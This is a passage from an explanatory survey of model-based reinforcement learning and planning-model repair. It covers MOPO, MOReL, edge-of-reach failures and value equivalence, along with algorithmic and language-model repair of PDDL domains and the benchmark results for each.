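
| Rollout length | Result on Hopper |
|---|---|
| 1 step throughout | much of the benefit of the best schedule |
| rising from 1 to 15 steps | best |
| 200 steps | worse than shorter rollouts, though the model was still fairly accurate |
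| 500 steps | too inaccurate to learn from |

Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation. Over 450 steps, the model's predictions drifted until the regular hopping motion was no longer recognisable. Yet the predicted and real returns of a trained Hopper policy stayed closely correlated, and across the other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. They suggest that a policy trained on short rollouts may not exploit the model at all, because it has little chance to build on a wrong prediction.

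### Learning from a fixed record

MBPO keeps collecting real data, which can correct the model where the policy exploits an error. In offline reinforcement learning, a program has to learn from a fixed dataset, such as records of medical treatment or human driving, because trying out half-trained policies would be dangerous or expensive.

Suppose a haulage company's records contain only a few crossings of a ford, nearly all successful, so the model estimates a 95 per cent chance of getting across. If trucks kept trying, the ones that got stuck would soon bring the estimate down towards the true 40 per cent. In offline training the model gets no new crossings to learn from, so the estimate stays at 95 per cent however long the planner searches, and the company discovers the error only when it uses the policy. Researchers call this problem distribution shift. The model learned from the states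 and actions of one policy, but the planner searches over policies that lead to different states and actions.

In 2020 two groups independently proposed pessimism as a remedy, which means lowering the predicted value of behaviour where the model is uncertain.

### MOPO: a penalty on uncertain steps

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact expression for how much a model overrates a policy. For each action, take the policy's true value from the next state the model predicts, and subtract its true value from the next state that really follows. Call the expected difference G(s, a). Then

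J_model(π) − J_world(π) = γ E[ G(s₀, a₀) + γ G(s₁, a₁) + γ² G(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where the states and actions come from rollouts in the model. At the ford, a truck that gets across is worth 10 and a stuck one is worth 0, so G is 0.95 × 10 − 0.40 × 10 = 5.5. Multiplied by γ = 0.9, this gives 4.95, which is exactly how much the model overrated the ford.

Nobody can compute G without knowing the real dynamics. MOPO therefore subtracts an estimate of the model's error from every reward:

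r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

If u is always at least the model's one-step error, λ = γ Rmax/(1 − γ) is large enough to guarantee that the penalised return never exceeds the real one. For the ford, λ is 90 and u must be at least 0.55, so the penalty is at least 49.5, ten times the actual overestimate. Any penalty above 1.26 would have made the planner take the road.

Under the same assumption, the return of the policy MOPO chooses is at least that of any other policy π minus 2λ times the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts. The policy that made the recordings mostly visits states the model predicts well, so its sum should be small, and MOPO's policy should do about as well as that policy or better.

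Real programs have no u with this property. Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted, and treated λ as a setting to tune. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes disagreement between networks as the typical choice in methods of this kind. In the original experiments, the two measures did about equally well on the benchmark tasks, but the predicted standard deviation did better on tasks that required new behaviour.

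The benchmark, D4RL, scores a random policy as 0 and an expert as 100. On twelve datasets from three simulated robots, MOPO scored higher than MBPO on eleven and had the best average of all the methods compared on six. A separate test without the penalty shows where it mattered. For the last two tasks in the table, the recordings show robots running straight ahead, and the new task was to jump, or to run at an angle of 30 degrees:

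| Task | MOPO | Same method, no penalty | Best recorded run |
|---|---|---|---|
| half-cheetah, mixed recordings | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,409 ± 429 | – |
| two-legged walker, mixed recordings | 1,916 ± 611 | 1,421 ± 359 | – |
| half-cheetah, jumping | 4,017 ± 144 | −981 ± 5,625 | 1,809 |
| ant, running at 30 degrees | 2,531 ± 137 | 19 ± 49 | 2,312 |

The penalty made no difference to the half-cheetah's average result when the policy could stay close to the recorded runs. It was decisive when the policy had to depart from them, and it still allowed the policy to beat the best recorded run. However, at 60 and 90 degrees, the ant did worse than the best recorded run.

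The penalty is still used. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts it to another learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, for use on real robots.

### MOReL: a state with no way out

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide all pairs of state and action into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's one-step error there is certain to be at most α. They then add an absorbing state called HALT and change the model as follows:

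- If (s, a) is unknown, the next state is HALT. From HALT, every action leads back to HALT. In all other cases, the learned model predicts the next state.
- The reward is −κ in HALT and r(s, a) everywhere else.

If the ford crossing is unknown, κ = 10 and γ = 0.9, a truck that tries to cross has a predicted return of 0.9 × (−10)/(1 − 0.9) = −90. In practice, MOReL trains four networks and treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. MOPO's penalty allows a few risky steps if the later reward is high enough, but MOReL doesn't allow any.

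Kidambi and colleagues prove that no policy's return in this pessimistic model exceeds its real return by more than a small amount, which depends on α and on errors in the starting states. They also prove a bound on the lost return, part of which depends on how soon the best policy would enter unknown territory. If it does so at step T, that part is 2Rmax γᵀ/(1 − γ). With Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 73 for T = 100 and 1.3 for T = 500.

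On the same twelve D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4, compared with 54.9 for CQL, a leading method without a world model, and 36.6 for MOPO. MOReL had the top score on five of the datasets. When the team ran the planner without HALT, it did about as well as some earlier offline methods at first, but on three of four simulated robots its performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. The team took this as a sign that the search was exploiting the model.

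The idea is still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout wherever its model is unreliable, and shows that this amounts to planning with an absorbing state like MOReL's.

### The price of pessimism

A penalty for uncertainty can't distinguish bad behaviour from good behaviour that nobody recorded. If the ford is the better route but the records contain few crossings, the penalty keeps the truck on the road. Aineto and Scala's sound planning models have the same drawback.

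Kidambi and colleagues prove that some of this loss is unavoidable, because on some problems every offline method must lose return roughly in proportion to the time the best policy spends outside the data. The quality of the data therefore matters a great deal. MOReL's walker scored 3,709 when it learned from data collected by a partly trained policy and 1,290 with data from a random one.

Pessimism can also give up reward unnecessarily. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a gambling machine with two arms and 100 pulls. The recorded data cover only the first arm, which pays 1 on half of its pulls. With a large enough penalty, the program always pulls the first arm, however much the second one pays. Their alternative averages over plausible models and lets the policy react to what it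 observes, so the policy tries the second arm for a while and then settles on the better one.

If the program tries the second arm ten times and that arm pays only 10 per cent of the time, the expected total falls from 50 to 46. If the arm pays 90 per cent of the time, the program earns about 90. This reasoning suits problems where a failed trial does little harm, unlike Schneider's cart and pole, where one failed trial carried a penalty of a million.

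### Perfect dynamics and a collapse

MOPO, MOReL and later methods like them attribute the trouble to errors in the dynamics model. If that is right, a perfect model should need no penalty and should do at least as well. Anya Sims, Cong Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself. The uncertainty was then zero, so the penalties vanished. They left everything else unchanged, including the short rollouts from recorded states. The table gives D4RL scores for MOBILE, the leading method with such a penalty:

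| Robot and recordings | Learned model, with penalty | True dynamics, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| half-cheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
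| walker, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

Five of the nine scores fell by more than 80 per cent. The paper's abstract calls this complete failure, which overstates the half-cheetah results, where two scores hardly changed.

Sims and colleagues blame what they call edge-of-reach states, which a rollout can reach only in its last step. For example, suppose a truck stands at stop 0 of a one-way road with stops 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step it can wait or drive to the next stop. Waiting at stop 0 earns 1, and everything else earns 0. With γ = 0.9, waiting at stop 0 forever is worth 10. The recordings contain only stop 0, the rollouts last two steps, and the model is perfect.

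A rollout can reach stop 2 only at its end. The critic uses its estimate for stop 2 as part of the target for stop 1, but no transition in training starts at stop 2, so that estimate is never corrected. If the untrained network gives stop 2 a value of 50, the estimated value of driving on is 0.9 × 50 = 45 at stop 1 and 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 at stop 0. That is more than 10, so the policy drives away from the only reward, even though the model's predictions are correct.

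The error can also grow. Raising a network's estimate for stop 1 will often raise its estimate for the similar stop 2 as well. If the estimate for stop 2 is always 1.2 times the estimate for stop 1, each round of updates multiplies both by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. After 100 rounds they are about 2,200 times as large.

The team reproduced this with a point moving in a plane under exactly known dynamics. The point started in a square 4 units wide, and rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began heading toward places it had not visited. After about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed, while the critic's values kept growing. When the researchers corrected the values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

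### How far the new explanation reaches

Sims and colleagues also checked whether errors in learned models could explain the collapse on D4RL. Without a penalty, the critic's values rose above 10 billion. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require predicted rewards of about 100 million per step. The predicted rewards were between 2 and 5 per step, and none of the three averages they report exceeded the true average.

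This rules out inflated rewards as the cause, but a model can also be wrong about where an action leads. If it wrongly predicts that the robot lands in an unfamiliar state, the reward for that step may be normal while the critic's value for the state is far too high. The runs with true dynamics show that the collapse doesn't require such errors, though they may still contribute when the model is learned.

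Sims and colleagues propose RAVL, a remedy that is also pessimistic, but about values instead of dynamics. It trains several critics and uses their lowest estimate in every target. If three critics' estimates for stop 2 are 50, 8 and −20, the target for driving there is 0.9 × (−20) = −18, so the truck stays where it is. With true dynamics, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets. The researchers retuned one of RAVL's settings for these runs, but the corresponding setting in the older method had no effect because that method's penalty was zero.

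They conclude that the older penalties worked by accident, because uncertainty about the dynamics tends to be high far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states are also more common. MOPO's penalty correlated with the spread of RAVL's critics at 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets, which only partly supports this explanation. On tasks with only image input, RAVL did better when they also kept a dynamics penalty. They accept that dynamics errors and edge-of-reach effects can occur together, but say the latter dominate on D4RL because its dynamics are easy to learn.

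MOReL is a less clear case. Its penalty is also zero under the true dynamics, so Sims and colleagues include it among the methods that fail. But Kidambi and colleagues trained their policies with the natural policy gradient, so the experiments with Soft Actor-Critic don't establish why MOReL's planner deteriorated without HALT.

Edge-of-reach states are less of a problem for MBPO when it can collect new data. A policy that heads for such a state will tend to reach it in the real environment, and later rollouts can then start from it.

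### Longer rollouts instead of a penalty

Ni and colleagues build on this analysis. If the error comes from the critic's estimate at the end of a rollout, a longer rollout should reduce its influence, because a target computed over H steps multiplies that estimate by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 adds 95 to the target after 5 steps but only 0.7 after 500. On the one-way road, 30-step rollouts would move the untested stop to number 30, where a value of 50 would add only about 2 at stop 0, so the truck would stay.

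Long rollouts give the model's errors more time to build up. The method, NEUBAY, therefore trains 100 networks and ends a rollout when their disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recordings. It doesn't lower rewards to penalize uncertainty. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

On twelve D4RL datasets it averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. Stricter stopping rules lowered the average. When rollouts stopped once disagreement reached the level exceeded by 10 per cent of the recorded steps, the average fell to 22.5 and the critic's values were far too high. Shorter rollouts are therefore not always safer, although the work of Jiang and colleagues on planning horizons might suggest that they are.

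The results show that pessimism can still help. Adding a small penalty hardly changed NEUBAY's average, and a large one lowered it to 57.4, but on one hopper dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY did best on poor or varied recordings and was weaker on narrow ones. On six maze tasks it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best other model-based method. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset in the true environment, which is common in this field but impossible for someone who has only recordings.

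### Perfect models in value expansion

Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022) had already tested perfect dynamics in a different kind of method, called value expansion. It uses the model to improve the critic's targets, by adding up predicted rewards for H steps before using the critic's estimate. In *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion*, they ran it on five simulated control tasks for H from 1 to 30, with both a learned model and the simulator itself as a perfect model.

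With the learned model, rollouts longer than 3 or 5 steps slowed learning on most tasks, and at 30 steps the half-cheetah failed to learn. With the oracle, longer rollouts helped, but most of the gain came in the first 5 or 10 steps, and the walker and the half-cheetah did slightly worse at 30. The team concluded that more accurate models would let the method learn from less data.

They soon revised this. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that learned models and the oracle needed similar amounts of data at the same rollout length. In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024), Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues extended the experiments to four simple video games and concluded that something other than model accuracy limits these methods. When they used the rollouts to improve the policy directly, long rollouts could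 do harm even with the oracle.

They left out methods such as MBPO, which train on predicted transitions as if they were real, because they considered it obvious that a perfect model would help these methods without limit. Sims and colleagues had found the opposite earlier that year for offline methods of this type. Both views can be right if the benefit depends on where rollouts can start. Collecting new real data keeps adding starting states, but a fixed dataset leaves some states permanently at the edge of what rollouts can reach.

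### Accuracy where decisions depend on it

The expression behind MOPO, G, is nonzero only if a wrong prediction changes the value of the next state. Suppose a model predicts that a truck will park in bay 1, but the truck always parks in bay 2. The one-step error is as large as it can be, but if both bays are equally good for unloading, G is zero and the error makes no decision worse.

In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues turned this into a principle called value equivalence. Take a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign values to states. A model is value equivalent to the world for these sets if, for every policy and every v, it gives the same result for

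expected reward + γ × expected v(s′)

from every state. Such a model can leave out whatever makes no difference to these results, which is useful when a network is too small to predict everything. The same year, Nathan Lambert and colleagues described the opposite approach as objective mismatch. Researchers usually train a model to give the recorded next states a high probability, but then use it to find a policy with a high return. The team found that a model with better one-step predictions did not always control a system better.

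Value equivalence holds only for the chosen policies, and a search may move to others. The ford model predicts the road's return exactly, so its errors don't matter for a truck that always takes the road. In *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021) apply much the same breakdown as Jiang and colleagues to a change of policy. They show that the real gain is at least the predicted gain minus the sizes of the model's errors for the new policy and the current one. When the truck switches from the road to the ford, the whole loss comes from the error for the new policy. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the exact model is left. So a model that had to be reliable wherever a search might go would lose the advantage of being simpler than the world.

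Fröhlich and colleagues removed the model's error for the current policy by taking the next state from a recording and using the model only to predict how a different action would change it. If the recorded position is 10.0, and the model predicts 10.4 for the recorded action and 11.0 for the new one, the corrected prediction is 10.0 + (11.0 − 10.4) = 10.6. The correction reduced the amount of data that existing methods needed, especially on simulated robots that were harder to control. It is exact only for the recorded actions, so the error for a new policy still depends on the model.

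In 2023, Jinke He and colleagues examined this problem in MuZero, a game-playing program whose model predicts rewards, values and its own likely moves, but not what the screen or board will look like. The model was poor at evaluating policies that differed from the ones it had learned from, which limited how much planning could improve on the policies it had learned from. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours moves to which its current policy already assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those.

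## Planning models repaired by algorithms and written by language models, 2023 to 2026

MuZero limits the effect of its model's errors by searching mostly among moves its policy already rates highly. People can correct a hand-written planning model more directly, by finding the faulty line and changing it. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers automated parts of this work. They catalogued common mistakes, developed algorithms that correct a model using plans known to work or fail, and used language models to write and repair models in PDDL.

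### Mistakes a program can find in the file

Sleath and Bercher (2023), in *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes*, listed errors that a program could detect by reading a planning model. A reader's summary from November 2023 gives six types of syntax error, such as using a predicate with the wrong number of arguments or declaring two types as subtypes of each other. It also gives five types of semantic error, which are signs that the modeller may have made a mistake:

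- an action that adds and deletes the same fact
- a precondition that can never hold
- a type, predicate or parameter that nothing uses
- an effect that never changes the state
- a predicate that no action can change

Sleath and Bercher published 56 flawed domains and tried well-known planners and editors on them. No tool found every error, and none was strictly better than another. They note in their data release that the tools' developers may since have fixed some of these gaps.

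None of these signs reveals the error in the truck domain, where `drive` lacks the effect `(not (truck-at ?from))`. A check for contradictory effects could even pass this flawed `drive` and flag the correct one, in which driving from A to A both adds and deletes `(truck-at A)`.

### Repair from plans that should work

*Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) describes a way to look for errors in a planning domain by running test plans, much as programmers run test cases. The algorithm takes a flawed domain and a plan that the modeller knows should work, and looks for the smallest set of changes to the domain that makes the plan work. Each change, called an atomic repair, adds or removes one predicate in the preconditions or effects of one action.

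Suppose the truck domain is correct except that `drive` has a needless precondition, `(empty)`. The four-step delivery now fails at the third step, because the truck is loaded when it has to drive back. Three atomic repairs could make that step applicable:

- remove `(empty)` from the preconditions of `drive`
- stop `load` from deleting `(empty)`
- make `load` add `(empty)`, which overrides the deletion

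The plan cannot work unless the modeller makes at least one of these changes. Lin and his co-authors call such a set a conflict. A hitting set contains at least one repair from every conflict, and the algorithm uses hitting sets as follows:

1. Find a smallest hitting set for the conflicts known so far. At the start there are none, so the set is empty.
2. Apply its repairs and run the test plans.
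3. If every plan works, stop. Otherwise, compute a new conflict from the first action that fails and return to step 1.

Any set of repairs that makes the plans work must hit every conflict, so it can't be smaller than the smallest hitting set. The first hitting set that passes the tests is therefore as small as possible.

In the truck example, the algorithm finds a single conflict and may return any of its three repairs, but only removing the needless precondition is correct. Either of the other two would replace a restrictive error with a permissive one, because the truck would still count as empty after loading and could load a second package. If two packages were waiting at A, the planner would plan to fetch both in one trip of six steps, although the real truck carries one package at a time and needs eight.

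Lin and colleagues tested the algorithm on 38 standard planning domains. They put an error into 10, 30 or 50 per cent of each domain's actions, which gave 5,460 pairs of a flawed domain and a plan. The algorithm repaired all but one within half a second. About 73 per cent of the repairs it returned undid one of the inserted errors, rising to about 76 per cent when several plans tested the same domain. The researchers do not treat these figures as a measure of quality, because a real modeller doesn't know where the errors are and can only judge whether a suggested repair looks plausible.

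Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot (2026), in *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, solve the same problem with a general constraint solver. Their program gives every precondition and effect in the test plan a switch that turns it off, and every effect that a repair could add a switch that turns it on. The solver looks for settings that make the plan work, allowing no repairs at first, then one, then two and so on. The modeller can leave parts of the plan open, for example "drive somewhere, load P there, drive back and unload it at D".

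Their program solved 4,648 of 4,655 fully specified plans within a minute, compared with 4,623 for the 2023 algorithm, though it was slower on most of them. When the plans left every argument open, it solved 437 of 440 within 15 minutes, while the best earlier method solved 202. The program accepts only one test plan, which must be one that should work, and they leave plans that should fail to future work.

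### Repair from plans that should fail

Testing a planning model on a plan that should work can't reveal an error that only makes the model too permissive. The four-step delivery already works in the truck domain with the missing delete effect, so an algorithm that tests only this plan would return the domain unchanged.

In *Told You That Will Not Work*, Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025) extended the method to negative plans, their term for plans that exploit errors in the model. The user supplies a plan that works in the model but not in the world, and states which action fails first. Trying the plan on a robot or in a simulator can often show which action that is. The algorithm then looks for repairs that make the action inapplicable in the model too.

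For the false delivery (drive to A, load P, unload P at D), the action that fails is `unload`. If each argument has to be of the right type, six single repairs would block it:

| Repair | Does the true four-step plan still work? |
|---|---|
| `drive` deletes `(truck-at ?from)` | yes |
| `load` no longer adds `(in-truck ?p)` | no |
| `unload` requires `(empty)` | no |
| `unload` requires `(at ?p ?place)` | no |
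| `unload` requires `(not (truck-at ?place))` | no |
| `unload` requires `(not (in-truck ?p))` | no |

With only the false plan as evidence, the algorithm might return any of these, including several that make unloading impossible. If the user also supplies the true plan, only adding the missing delete effect passes both tests.

Repairs can interfere with each other, so the algorithm also records conflicts that depend on a condition. Suppose it first tries changing `load` so that it no longer puts the package in the truck. The true plan then fails at `unload`, which requires the package to be there. The algorithm records that if `load` loses this effect, `unload` must lose the matching precondition. This repair now requires two changes, so the algorithm tries the remaining single changes next.

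Even with both kinds of test, the smallest repair may not be the right one. Suppose the domain has a predicate `(open ?place)`, and the modeller forgot two lines, the delete effect of `drive` and a precondition that lets the truck unload only at an open place. In the modeller's two tests, the three-step plan failed at `unload` on Sunday, when the depot was closed, and the four-step plan worked on Monday, when it was open.

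Adding either missing line is enough to pass both tests, so the algorithm adds only one and returns a domain that still has the other error. If it adds the precondition, the planner will still put the truck in two places on weekdays. If it adds the delete effect, the planner will still send the truck to a closed depot on Sundays.

Finding the smallest repair can also take a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues prove that deciding whether k changes are enough is NP-complete for domains without variables, even if every test plan is negative. A program can therefore check a proposed repair quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

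The proof turns the problem of finding a small hitting set into a repair problem. For the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the planning domain has one action with no preconditions, which should fail in two tasks. One task starts with only fact 3 true, and the other with only fact 1 true. Requiring fact 2 blocks the action in both tasks, just as the number 2 belongs to both sets. The proof depends on repairs adding only positive preconditions. Otherwise, two changes would always be enough, because requiring a fact to be both true and false blocks the action everywhere.

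### How well repair from failed plans works

Lin and colleagues seeded 15 standard domains with both permissive and restrictive errors. They used a planner to find plans that worked in the flawed domain but not the correct one, and vice versa. They ran each repair method five times because the hitting-set solver chooses at random among repairs of equal size.

On average over the 15 domains, the repairs fixed 26 per cent of the seeded errors with only positive plans and 44 per cent with both positive and negative plans. The share of repairs that fixed a seeded error stayed about the same, at 70 and 67 per cent respectively. The paper's figures show that using both kinds of plan made this share higher in five domains, left it equal in three and made it lower in seven, although the paper says it was higher in more than half. Negative plans therefore helped the algorithm find more of the errors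 but did not make an individual repair more likely to be correct.

The team also made three flawed domains by hand, inspired by problems in robotics. In one version of Blocksworld, where an arm stacks blocks, they removed the requirement that a block be clear before the arm lifts it or puts another on top. In another version, they removed a requirement that the arm be empty and an effect that makes it empty again. They made similar changes to Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, so one gripper could hold several balls. With both kinds of plan, the algorithm found every error in all five runs and suggested no wrong repairs. With only positive plans, it found nothing in two of the domains, because their errors did not rule out any plan that should work.

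In these experiments, the planner used the correct domain to produce the negative plans. Modellers do not have a correct domain, so they have to wait for a plan to fail or look for failures in a simulator. Bercher and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Sreedharan and Katz that automates the search in a simulator. It starts from a model that allows every plan that works and possibly some that don't. A planner generates varied plans, a simulator tests them, and the method corrects the model wherever one fails.

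Some errors never cause an action to fail. The truck that carries an unsealed drum of solvent completes every step of its plan, so the user would have to notice the spill and declare that `load` should have been inapplicable. The algorithm could then add a precondition, but only if the domain already had a predicate such as `(sealed ?p)`, because atomic repairs cannot introduce new ones. A method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024 can introduce new predicates. It uses a language model to explain why a plan failed and changes the preconditions accordingly.

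A modeller might prefer to state a general rule, such as "no truck is ever in two places at once", instead of collecting failed plans. In 2025, Bercher and colleagues knew of no repair method that could enforce such a rule, although programs could already infer from a model which facts never hold together. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot cite work from the same year by Gigante, Leofante and Micheli that comes close to doing so. In one version of the problem Gigante and colleagues study, every valid plan for a task must satisfy a temporal logic specification, which could include the truck rule.

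Checking what else a repair has changed is also hard. Bercher and colleagues warn that a repair made to allow one plan may unpredictably rule out others. Comparing all the plans the model allows before and after the repair can be much harder than finding the repair.

### Making a forbidden state unreachable

*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026), like Shrinah and Eder's goal-constrained verification, uses a planner to look for routes to an unwanted state. It sets that state as the goal, and its programs change the actions until no plan can reach it.

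Their example is an approval process in which no application should be both approved and escalated. The planner does both by submitting the application, escalating it, and then approving it directly. One fix they suggest is to allow direct approval only for clients marked as safe. Another is to remove "escalated" from the effects of the escalation step, though that step would then no longer escalate the application.

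The programs may add preconditions, remove add effects and add delete effects. When preconditions can only require facts to be true, none of these changes can create a new plan. Pozanco and colleagues compare three approaches:

- ALLMIN lists every plan that reaches the forbidden state without repeating a state. An optimization program then finds the fewest changes that block them all. Two faster variants stop at 10 or 100 plans, so they may leave other routes open.
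- A search tries changes one after another. After each change it calls a planner, and if the planner still finds a plan, the search next tries only changes that would block that plan. Breadth-first search tries all single changes before any pairs, so it finds the fewest. Depth-first search keeps adding changes along one branch.
- Action goal achievers analysis (AGA) counts how many actions can produce each missing fact of the forbidden state. It picks the fact with the fewest and removes it from the effects of all those actions, without any search.

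They tested the methods on 40 artificial tasks and 50 small tasks from standard domains, with a limit of 30 minutes each:

| Method | Tasks made safe, out of 90 | Finds the fewest changes? |
|---|---|---|
| AGA | 90 | not always |
| ALLMIN with 100 plans | 49 | only if it lists every plan |
| depth-first search, up to 15 changes | 43 | not always |
| breadth-first search | 42 | yes |

On the artificial tasks, AGA made about 48 per cent more changes than necessary. Without a small limit on the number of plans, ALLMIN ran out of memory on 43 tasks, and when limited to 10 plans it left the forbidden state reachable in 50. The team also tried Monte Carlo tree search, assuming that a task is closer to safe when the route to the forbidden state is longer, but it did no better than the simpler searches.

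Some repairs exploited the way the problem was defined. In Blocksworld, a program could disable any action by requiring block d to be on top of itself. In a satellite domain, one search required an instrument to be calibrated already before it could be calibrated. Pozanco and colleagues point out that users can rule out the Blocksworld trick by restricting the allowed changes.

A more serious problem is that their definition doesn't require legitimate plans to keep working. Suppose the forbidden state has the truck at both D and A, and the truck can only drive from D to A and back. The programs change each of these drives separately, so the correct repair takes two changes, making each drive delete the place it started from. But one change is enough to make the forbidden state unreachable. If the drive to A no longer adds `(truck-at A)`, the truck in the model never leaves D. AGA would return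 this repair. A method that minimizes changes would return this or another one-change repair, all of which make the delivery impossible.

The repaired model is also false, because a real truck that drives to A still arrives there. Shielding makes more sense when engineers can change the real system to match the model, for example by making approval software block approval of an escalated application. Shielding covers only the given objects and starting state, so a new depot or a different starting point requires another check.

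### Domain models written by language models

Repair algorithms start from an existing planning model. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write one from a description in ordinary language. A conventional planner then uses that model to search for plans, so the plans depend on the preconditions and effects that the language model wrote.

In 2023, Guan and colleagues had a language model write the actions one at a time and correct its PDDL using messages from a syntax checker. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, compared later versions of this approach. They tested nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on about 100 domains. The table gives averages over the nine:

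| How the language model writes the domain | Parses at first | Parses after up to three corrections |
|---|---|---|
| all at once | 32% | 87% |
| one action at a time | 65% | 93% |
| one part of an action at a time | 61% | 93% |

A syntax checker can't detect missing preconditions, so a file that omits them can parse and still describe the wrong world. After corrections, models that wrote one action at a time scored 64 out of 100 on preconditions and 70 on effects for agreement with a reference domain. The researchers suggest that descriptions usually state what an action does but leave its conditions implicit.

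In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resulting plans were valid. They wrote 24 new domains by hand, because language models have probably seen the standard ones in training, and tested nine models on them. When the models wrote one action at a time and could revise earlier ones, their domains parsed in 94 per cent of the easy cases, 89 per cent of the medium ones and 71 per cent of the hard ones.

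For the 16 easy and medium domains, a planner produced up to 100 plans for each of two problems, once with the generated domain and once with the reference. The researchers counted the two domains as equivalent only if every plan from each was valid in the other. GPT-5-mini had the best result, with 5 of the 16 generated domains equivalent to their references. Because a single invalid plan is enough to fail, this result doesn't show what share of the plans were valid. Some of the differences may be reasonable modelling choices, since the prompts for this result gave only the names and parameters of the actions.

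The hard domains used features that this planner didn't support, so the researchers compared single plans on four problems for each of eight domains. GPT-OSS-120B's domains agreed with the reference most often. In 34 per cent of cases, the plan found in the generated domain was valid in the reference domain, and the reference plan was valid in the generated one. Across all nine models, the most common discrepancy was a generated domain that was too permissive. It accepted the reference plan, but the planner used it to produce a plan that was invalid in the reference domain. If the reference is right about the world, these invalid plans exploit errors in the generated domains, even though nobody was searching for errors. The researchers attribute them to missing preconditions.

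ALPSBench also tests whether language models can find errors in existing actions. When asked whether a specific kind of error was present, the models were right 83 per cent of the time for added predicates and 71 per cent for missing ones. They could name the faulty predicate in 55 per cent of cases when it had been added and 45 per cent when it was missing. Tantakoun and colleagues conclude that missing predicates are harder to detect in every format, but their multiple-choice results show the opposite, with 75 per cent correct for missing predicates and 70 per cent for added ones. Including two worked examples in the prompt nearly closed the gap in naming the predicate. The models also reported an error in about 29 per cent of the cases where the right answer was that there was none.

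### Repair by language models

The models in both benchmarks were older than some of those in an August 2026 study of repair. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, gave language models 12 of the flawed domains that Lin's team had made in 2025. In one condition, a model saw only the domain and had to infer the intended rules from the names of actions and predicates. In the other, it also saw the test plans. The table compares the two best models, at their highest reasoning effort, with Lin's algorithm:

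| Method | Repairs that fixed a seeded error | Seeded errors fixed | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin's algorithm | 69% | 41% | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, domain only | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| GLM 5.2, with test plans | 94% | 76% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, domain only | 61% | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with test plans | 85% | 83% | 92% |

Language models quickly got better at repairing planning domains. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, fixed 38 per cent of the seeded errors when given only the domain, less than half the share that GLM 5.2 fixed.

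Lin's algorithm treats names such as `load` and `unload` as arbitrary labels. It also has no basis for fixing an error that no test plan reveals. A language model can infer that a truck should leave the place it drives away from, even if no test involves that mistake. This advantage depends on informative names, and Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out one domain because its names are deliberately misleading.

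The advantage may also come partly from memorization. The 12 domains are altered versions of planning competition domains that have been public for years. Tantakoun and colleagues note that chatbots can often reproduce whole competition domains such as Blocksworld, so a language model might restore a missing line because it has memorized the original file. The study doesn't test the same models on newly written domains. It also ran each model only once per domain.

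The language models' repairs were also not guaranteed to pass the tests. GLM 5.2 passed 82 per cent on average without the test plans, but only 6 per cent in Thoughtful, a domain based on a card game. Modellers can catch such failures by running the test plans on a suggested repair before they accept it, which takes little computation. But in the Sunday and Monday example, a repair that adds only one of the two missing lines would also pass this check.

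## Generative world models for games and robots, 2025 and 2026

Generative world models are neural networks that predict video. Since 2025, researchers have used them to train policies for complicated games and physical robots. Correcting an error in such a model means changing its training or data, whereas an engineer can correct a PDDL domain by editing the faulty line.

### Dreamer 4

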